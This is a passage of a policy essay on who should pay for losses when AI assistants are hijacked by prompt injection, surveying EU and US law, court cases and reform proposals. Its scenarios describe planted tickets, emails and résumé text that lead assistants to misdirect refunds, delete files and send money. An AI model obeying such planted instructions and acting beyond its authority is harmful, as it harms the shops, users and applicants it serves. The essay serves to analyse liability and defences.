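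The AI Act's test for general-purpose models is whether anyone can use, modify and redistribute the model, and whether its weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. DeepSeek's weights, released under the MIT License, could pass this test. Commission guidelines from 2025 exclude licences that limit commercial use or require large companies to obtain separate permission. Liquid AI's licence and Meta's licence for Llama 3.3 would therefore probably fail. Meta's requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a separate licence.

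The Product Liability Directive and the CRA describe open source in terms of shared source code. Weights are not source code in the ordinary sense, and few labs publish everything needed to recreate them. A court that read this strictly could decide that even weights under an MIT licence aren't open source. This probably matters less than it seems, because both laws cover only products that reach the market through commercial activity. They exclude volunteers and include companies acting commercially, however open the licence is.

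Applications benefit even less from being open source. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the Act's exception for open-source systems "surprisingly limited". The exception doesn't cover high-risk systems or prohibited uses, and open-source chatbots must still identify themselves as AI.

The word "prototype" has even less effect:

| Law | What a "beta" or "prototype" label changes |
|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Very little, since free products count and a warning can't make an unsafe product safe |
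| Cyber Resilience Act | Unfinished software can be available for a limited test period if a clear notice says that it doesn't comply |
| AI Act | Nothing once the system is on the market or in service |
| US negligence law | It may affect what users could reasonably expect, but doesn't remove the duty of care |

Of these, only the CRA's allowance was designed for prototypes. It covers the time needed to test the software and gather feedback, so it would be unlikely to cover an assistant that a shop has used for a year with a "beta" notice.

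### Negligence, defects and deception in the US

In the US, someone harmed by an override would mostly rely on state law. The most general claim is negligence, where the victim must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm.

Judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if $B<PL$, where $B$ is the burden of a precaution, $P$ is the probability of harm without it and $L$ is the size of the loss. In the earlier invented example of safeguard costs, a code check cost \$1,000 and prevented \$25,000 of losses, so omitting it would look careless. Omitting the \$8,000 detector would look careless if it prevented \$20,000 of losses, but not if attackers adapted and it prevented only \$5,000. Courts rarely have such exact figures, but the comparison shows why a builder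 might be at fault for omitting a cheap check without being at fault for failing to buy every product on the market.

Another obstacle for the shop is that negligence law in most states doesn't compensate purely financial losses unless the parties have a special relationship or some other exception applies. Judges generally expect businesses to deal with those losses in their contracts. The firm might therefore owe more in damages if its carelessness let the assistant cause a fire than if it let the assistant give away £200,000.

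The firm could also argue that the person who wrote the ticket caused the loss. But a defendant can still be responsible for a loss involving someone else's crime if the crime was a foreseeable result of the defendant's carelessness. Published attacks and warnings make foreseeability easier to prove against a builder in 2026 than in 2022.

#### Defective products

Strict product liability doesn't depend on carelessness, but American courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its replies. That decision came early in the case and doesn't bind other courts. An injured customer could use similar reasoning in a claim over an assistant whose design let strangers' text control it, but would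 often have to show that a safer design was feasible. This kind of claim normally doesn't cover purely financial losses either.

#### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A firm that advertised its assistant as impossible to trick would run a serious risk of a deception claim, since public tests have repeatedly shown that assistants can be tricked. Even without a false promise, weak security can be unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. In 2015, a federal appeals court accepted that the FTC could use this power against the hotel company Wyndham over poor data security. Individuals can't sue under the FTC's statute, but many states have similar laws that let them.

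California also lets residents sue certain larger businesses if inadequate security exposes particular kinds of personal information. Each resident can claim about \$100 to \$800 per incident without proving a financial loss. A small shop would often fall below the law's size thresholds, and exposing only a name and address wouldn't be enough to sue.

#### California's AB 316

AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In the refund case, this applies to the lab, the firm and the shop. Utah has a similar rule for violations of its consumer protection laws.

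AB 316 doesn't make any of them automatically liable. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case, and defendants can still dispute what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and how much others were at fault. In a prompt injection case, the firm has little need to argue that the AI acted on its own, because it can blame the person who planted the text. AB 316 allows that argument, whereas under the EU's directive, blaming that person can't reduce what the firm owes an injured person.

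### What courts have decided

No reported judgment appears to have settled who must compensate victims of prompt injection. The closest cases involve a related technology or a different question.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's false statement about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay about C\$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision supports holding a deployer responsible for what its assistant tells customers, but nobody had attacked the chatbot, so it doesn't address how an attacker's involvement would change the result.

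In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs a medical AI service, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in Massachusetts, alleging that Pathway had used prompt injection to extract OpenEvidence's system prompt. OpenEvidence was suing an alleged attacker. If a customer instead sued a product's owner for leaving it open to attack, the case would raise different questions about reasonable security.

### Four releases

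#### A volunteer's model

A student fine-tunes a small open-weight model on a home computer and uploads it under the MIT License, with no payment, adverts or related business. The Product Liability Directive and the CRA don't apply, because there is no commercial activity. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models probably don't apply either. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

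In the US, a victim could sue the student for negligence, but would struggle to show that the student owed a duty to strangers who used somebody else's application. AB 316 would stop the student from blaming the AI but wouldn't create that duty.

If the student published a complete application, such as a tool for ranking job applicants, the open-source exception for systems wouldn't cover it, because that use is high-risk. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act applies in many more cases than AI researchers realise. The student's best defence would be that the tool never reached the market commercially or entered service.

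#### A commercial open-weight developer

A lab outside the EU that publishes its main model under the MIT License and sells access to a hosted version can hardly call the release non-commercial if the free weights help attract paying customers. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* also lists public repositories as places where a developer can put a general-purpose model on the market. The lab therefore needs a copyright policy and a training-data summary, and has further duties if the model poses systemic risk.

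None of this requires the lab to train the model to resist instructions in tickets. Product liability gives the lab some reason to do so, because it could be liable for a defective component. But a claimant would first have to establish that weights count as software rather than mere information, and then answer the lab's argument that the builder designed the application badly.

The claimant might also have trouble finding anyone to sue in place of the lab. The directive makes importers and authorised representatives liable for foreign manufacturers, but a downloaded file may have no separate importer. According to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, Article 54(6) of the Act exempts most foreign developers of open models from appointing a representative. The builder in the EU is probably easier to sue.

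#### A start-up's public beta

In January 2027, the two-person firm releases a free home assistant that reads email and organises files. It calls the program a beta and warns that it may make mistakes. A planted email then makes the assistant delete a user's family photos and send £2,000 to a stranger.

Under the Product Liability Directive, the user can claim for the photos if they can't be restored for free. A free beta from a business is still a product on the market, and the warning doesn't make it safe. The Directive doesn't cover the £2,000 because it is a purely financial loss, so the user would need to claim for it under contract law, payment rules or negligence.

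The program is installed on the user's computer, so the CRA's reporting duty probably applies as soon as the firm learns of the attack. The firm won't have to meet the security requirements until December 2027, and even then it could test unfinished software that doesn't meet them, if the test is short and clearly marked. In California, a court could consider the beta warning when deciding what the user should have expected. The warning would help the firm less if its advertisements invited people to connect their main email account.

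#### An employer's internal tool

A company might download an open-weight model and build a tool that ranks job applications for its own recruiters. If it never offers the tool to anyone else, the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply. The AI Act does, because using a system in-house for its intended purpose counts as putting it into service. The company is then both provider and deployer of a high-risk system, even if its staff think of the tool as an experiment.

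From 2 December 2027, a newly introduced tool would have to resist hidden instructions in résumés to an appropriate degree. The employer would also have to ensure human oversight of the tool and tell applicants that it is being used. A private employer that started using the tool before that date could avoid most of these duties if it made no significant changes to the tool's design.

A better candidate who lost an interview to someone who used hidden text would still find it hard to recover anything. The loss is financial, so the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover it, and a missed interview doesn't prove that the candidate would have got the job. Discrimination law could help if the tool also disadvantaged people because of their sex or ethnicity, but a planted instruction that favours one applicant doesn't necessarily do that. Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply,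 the rejected candidate may be owed an explanation of the system's role in the decision, but would first need a reason to suspect the ranking was wrong.

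## Who should bear the risk?

The firm that builds an application should normally be the first held responsible for an override, because it decides what a hijacked model can do. A deployer should be responsible for the access it grants. Commercial developers should have narrower duties, mainly to test their models for override and publish the results. The argument for this division starts with an old idea in accident law, which applies less clearly to open-weight models than its supporters sometimes suggest.

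### The cheapest preventer

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to make whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply pay for the harm it causes. That party will then compare the price of each precaution with the loss it would prevent.

If everyone could bargain freely, it might not matter who pays for the harm. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this idea, from the economist Ronald Coase, with a steam train that sets fire to crops. If the cheapest remedy is to plant clover, which burns less easily, a railway that had to pay for the fires could pay the farmer to plant it. Nobody can make such a deal in the refund case, because the lab doesn't know that the two-person firm downloaded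 its weights, and neither has ever spoken to the customer whose refund goes astray.

The person who writes the ticket could prevent the attack most easily, simply by leaving out a sentence. But the shop often can't recover the money from that person, so somebody else usually has to absorb the loss. A reader commenting on the same essay argues that designing a product against malice is often inefficient because an intelligent adversary can react to the design. The comment is about people who misuse a product themselves, whereas an honest shop can't do anything about a stranger's malice. Still, the point about adversaries favours precautions that attackers can't get round by rewording a ticket, such as a check against the warehouse record.

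The developer can improve every future copy of its model at once but doesn't see how people use it. The maintainers of serving software can fix forged role markers for thousands of hosts. The builder can write the code that limits refunds, and the shop knows what an unusual refund looks like. The clerk and the customer whose address leaks can do very little.

Invented numbers show how these advantages combine. Suppose 1,000 firms build on the same model, and each faces one attack a year, which succeeds half the time. A successful attack costs \$1,000 at 950 of the firms and \$20,000 at the other 50, which have connected payments. The developer can spend \$100,000 on training that cuts the success rate to 10 per cent. A builder can spend \$1,500 on a code check that prevents the harm completely. The table gives the yearly total of precautions and remaining losses, both if the training works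 as planned and if attackers adapt to it and still succeed 40 per cent of the time:

| Who takes precautions | Total if training works | Total if attackers adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | \$975,000 | \$975,000 |
| The developer | \$295,000 | \$880,000 |
| The 50 builders with payments | \$550,000 | \$550,000 |
| The developer and those 50 builders | \$270,000 | \$555,000 |
| All 1,000 builders | \$1,500,000 | \$1,500,000 |

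If the training works, the developer is the best single party to act, though the total cost is lowest when the 50 builders add their checks too. If attackers adapt, the checks account for nearly all of the reduction in losses, and the training costs slightly more than it saves. Real help desks probably fall in between, since most customers who try a trick won't spend weeks refining it. The developer can't tell which 50 builders need a check, and a small builder can't harden the model as cheaply as the developer can, so if either one bore the whole loss, the other would have too little reason to act.

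### Making developers pay

Supporters of developer liability rely on that advantage of scale. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports a growing consensus among scholars, with a range of caveats, that developers can reduce losses most cheaply, though it doesn't argue the point itself. The paper covers frontier AI and the very large losses it could cause, so the consensus may not extend to a loss as small as a £400 refund.

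*The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead* (Segal, 2026) argues that courts tend to blame the person nearest the accident, such as a doctor who relied on a medical AI system, even if that person had little control over the system's faults. Segal would place liability on the "Best Algorithmic Risk Governor", whoever can best observe, evaluate and manage risks across the whole system. Signs of this role include control over training data, model design and monitoring, and the ability to see how the system performs across a population.

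This describes a closed hosted service well. Its developer controls the training and handles many customers' traffic, so it could notice the same planted sentence appearing in many inboxes. With open weights, the lab controls the data and the design, but whoever runs each copy controls the monitoring, and often nobody sees the traffic across all copies. Segal's argument therefore supports liability for closed developers more strongly than for open-weight ones, even though open-weight models are easier to override on average.

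A negligence rule would deal with part of this problem, because the lab would pay only if it had been careless, not for every injection that got through. Ramakrishnan offers a qualified defence of negligence liability for developing and releasing foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build. An essay in Lawfare argues for negligence over product liability because negligence focuses on the people who make AI systems rather than on unsafe features. Under such a rule, a lab might be liable for skipping cheap training that was known to work, or for hiding a test in which its model followed instructions from unauthorised people.

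A large lab is also more likely than a two-person firm to have the money to compensate a victim. That matters a great deal to the victim, but it is little evidence of who could have prevented the attack, and insurance could enable the small firm to pay too.

### Making builders and deployers pay

When an application can take actions, its builder can usually take the cheapest reliable precaution, such as capping payments. Builder liability could also push model developers to improve resistance to overrides, without a court having to examine a training run, because builders who expect to pay for harm from overrides will prefer resistant models. This works only if builders can compare models' resistance before choosing one.

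*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) gives another reason to hold these companies responsible. The more independence people attribute to software, the more its suppliers will try to limit their liability for what it does. In the refund case, the firm and the shop, not the assistant, decided that it would have access to a payment account.

Small builders can't pay for large losses. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) gives liability two purposes, compensating people who are harmed and encouraging companies to be careful. Liability may achieve neither with the two-person firm. With £20,000 in the bank, the firm stands to lose about the same whether an attack costs its clients £20,000 or £200,000. The larger risk therefore gives it little extra reason to take care, and clients who lose £200,000 won't recover most of it.

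Whether deployers should bear the risk depends largely on whether they can notice that something is wrong. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, use an economic model to compare liability for developers with liability for operators when an AI system invents false information. They find that operator liability can be desirable only if it leads operators to monitor the system, and that the best rule may change as the technology does. The same condition makes sense for planted instructions, although these are harder to spot than ordinary errors because an attacker may hide them. Holding the shop liable for a run of unusual refunds would encourage it to review them, but holding it liable for a distorted summary that even a careful clerk could not have noticed would achieve much less.

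### Dividing the loss

*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes giving responsibility for each risk to whichever party can best prevent, monitor or control it. The agent's provider would be responsible for actions beyond the agent's authority, missing logs and misleading claims of compliance. The platform on which the agent acts would be responsible for careless authentication, and the account holder for fraudulent instructions or for knowingly overriding required warnings. In the refund case, the provider is roughly the two-person firm, the platform is the payment company and the account holder is the shop. The scheme does not cover a lab that only publishes weights, so any duty to train or test the model would have to come from another rule.

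Dividing liability can also leave the victim waiting while three companies blame one another. It would be simpler for the victim to claim from the business they dealt with, which could then recover the money from the builder if the builder had made the application carelessly. The builder could in turn recover from a developer that had misled it about the model. M3AAWG, an industry group that works against online abuse, wants organisations to agree in advance how developers and deployers divide responsibility, which is much cheaper than arguing about it after a loss.

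Any arrangement for assigning risk needs records. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* calls for durable logs that distinguish what a person intended from what an agent did.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) sets out two alternatives to ordinary liability. The "carrot" gives companies immunity in return for measures such as outside audits and disclosure, while the "net" is a no-fault scheme that pays victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. The net would help someone who can't prove which company's mistake exposed their address. But if every company paid the same amount into the scheme, careful companies would subsidise careless ones.

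### The open-source objection

Open-source advocates object that liability for developers could stop people from giving software away. A company that sells access to a model can raise its price to cover expected claims, but a developer who releases a model for free can't. A lab might therefore offer only a hosted service, and a volunteer might publish nothing. Builders would then depend on a few large vendors, and researchers would lose the weights they need to develop protections such as Meta-SecAlign.

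The worry predates prompt injection. In 2023, the Python Software Foundation warned that an early draft of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act could make it liable for products containing Python code, even though it earned nothing from them. In 2024, Meta argued that California's SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, would discourage open releases. The governor vetoed the bill. These critics had an interest in the outcome, but their point could still be right.

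The objection is weaker for prompt override than for misuse. A lab can't control what a criminal does with a downloaded model, but before release it can train the model to follow its owner's instructions over a stranger's. Meta-SecAlign showed that hardening a finished model can also cost little, so a modest duty is unlikely to change the plans of a commercial lab that publishes weights to attract customers, though it could easily change a student's.

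One option is to exempt non-commercial releases, as EU law largely does. The Cyber Resilience Act also sets lighter duties for foundations that support open-source software intended for commercial use. These foundations must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they don't face fines. An exemption still leaves a gap, because a volunteer's popular version of a model can spread a weakness as widely as a company's version.

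Another reply is to limit developers' duties to testing and disclosure. A lab that published a poor score would have done its duty, and a builder who then connected the model to a payment account would bear most of the consequences. This rule seems proportionate for commercial open-weight labs. It preserves free release and gives builders the information they most need and often can't afford to produce.

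*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would protect participating developers from tort claims over harm that users cause by misusing a model. Developers would still have duties under statutes such as consumer protection laws. The proposal fits prompt injection awkwardly because the attacker is not always the user. A customer who types an attack into a public chat window is arguably a user misusing the model. If the customer puts the same sentence in a ticket that a clerk handles with the model, the user is the clerk, who has misused nothing. A victim's claim against the developer could then depend on whether the attack came through the chat window or the ticket. The proposal also considers a weaker version in which a claimant could overcome the protection with evidence, which would make the distinction less harsh.

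### CAISI's agent standards

US agencies have so far concentrated on voluntary standards. CAISI began the current work in January 2026 by asking companies and researchers how to measure and improve agents' security, through NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) followed in February. It has three parts: voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, support for open protocols that let agents work together, and research on security tests and on how agents prove their identity.

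*Securing AI Agent Systems*, a Technology Policy Institute digest by Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), reports that the request drew more than 80 substantive replies. Commenters most often said that NIST should extend its existing security frameworks to cover agents. Some, including Perplexity and CrowdStrike, also wanted at least one fixed control outside the model. The official summary, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), reports wide agreement that agents create new threats and that these threats are holding back adoption. Commenters asked the government for practical guidance, information-sharing and standards.

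*Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reports that an order from President Trump replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" as the government's term. CAISI's website now calls it NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its stated role is still to test systems and help industry write voluntary standards. It also represents the US against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so it is unlikely to promote anything like the EU's mandatory rules.

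By early December 2026, most published work on agents was groundwork. In October, NIST published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, part of a series on how agents identify themselves and prove what they are authorized to do. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, with comments due by 18 December. The taxonomy could help a builder and an insurer agree on what counts as an injection, but it doesn't require either to prevent one.

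Even a voluntary standard could change who bears losses. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to treat a published NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care, and expect government buyers and insurers to adopt it too. If the standard recommended payment caps, the two-person firm would find it hard to defend omitting them. The standard could also favour companies whose products already match it. ACT, a trade association for app developers, warned that guidance written with huge cloud companies in mind could lock out small developers. Wallsten and Oh Lam say ACT was the only commenter to raise this directly.

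### What should change

Several possible reforms have backers in that consultation, though some of those backers sell the product they recommend. Okta, for example, sells identity services and wants agents to have "first-class digital identities". The backers below support the general idea, not necessarily the version discussed here:

| Proposal | Some backers | Who would pay at first |
|---|---|---|
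| Override tests published with each model | CAISI, and Google, which wants shared benchmarks for agents | Model developers |
| Safe defaults in serving software and frameworks | Cognition AI, which wants agents isolated in virtual machines | Software maintainers |
| Limited permissions for prototypes | Booz Allen, Palo Alto Networks and Red Hat, for agents in general | Builders |
| Incident reporting | Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network | Builders, hosts and whoever runs the database |
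| Security tests in public procurement | CAISI and the US General Services Administration, for AI evaluation generally | Government and its suppliers |
| Compulsory insurance | *Delegation Rights*, for high-risk providers | Builders, through premiums |

Requiring developers to publish test results would probably achieve the most for the money. A useful report would cover both fixed attacks and attackers who adapt, because a developer could train a model on the fixed attacks and get a nearly perfect score on them. It would also state how many attempts the attackers had and whether reasoning and external filters were on. Volunteer developers could be exempt, and public evaluators could test their most popular models.

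Safe defaults would help builders who have never heard of prompt injection, because they wouldn't have to do anything. Serving software could turn forged role markers into ordinary text, and installation commands could keep a model's port closed to the internet. Maintainers would have to do this work, often without pay from the firms that benefit. Public money could help, and NIST's agent initiative already points to a National Science Foundation programme for securing open-source software. Stricter defaults will break some applications, so hosts need a way to change them, preferably with an explanation of the risk.

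For prototypes, limited permissions would mean made-up data, low payment limits and expiring passwords until someone has reviewed the application. The OpenID Foundation (2026) calls people sharing their own credentials with agents the most pressing threat, partly because logs then don't show whether the person or the agent acted. M3AAWG recommends giving each agent a separate identity and short-lived credentials that are kept out of prompts. No regulator could inspect every weekend project, but payment and email companies could make restricted accounts the default for agents.

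Requirements should depend on what an application can do rather than follow a rigid list of controls. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, argues that rules designed for one kind of AI can cause harm in another context. BSA, which represents software companies, told NIST that fixed policies are difficult to enforce because agents often switch between tools, as Cybersecurity Dive reports. This difficulty matters more for OpenClaw than for a refund assistant.

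Incident reporting would address the shortage of evidence about real losses. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network want a database similar to CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both said that the government's existing incident rules don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm, as happens in the refund case. Reporting rules would therefore need to cover harmful actions an agent takes with valid credentials. A small firm won't volunteer evidence that a client could use to sue it, so the rules would also need to give honest reports some protection, but victims should keep their right to claim.

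Procurement rules would affect large suppliers sooner than small ones. NIST says CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, will support evaluations for USAi, a government AI service. Adding an override test to those evaluations would give vendors a commercial reason to improve their protections against override, and private buyers could copy the requirement. For an open-weight model, the company selling the finished service is the natural one to test, because the developer may not be involved in the sale.

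Compulsory insurance should come last. *Delegation Rights* suggests that high-risk providers may have to buy insurance or post a bond (money set aside for claims) before they can be certified. This would protect victims when a builder goes bankrupt, and insurers could charge less for systems with good permissions. But AI insurers have published almost no loss records, and some ordinary policies exclude AI. If the refund firm had to buy cover that no insurer would sell it, the requirement would amount to a ban. Applying the requirement first to applications that can move large sums or cause physical injury would limit that danger. A cap on the refund assistant's payments could then keep it below the threshold for compulsory insurance.
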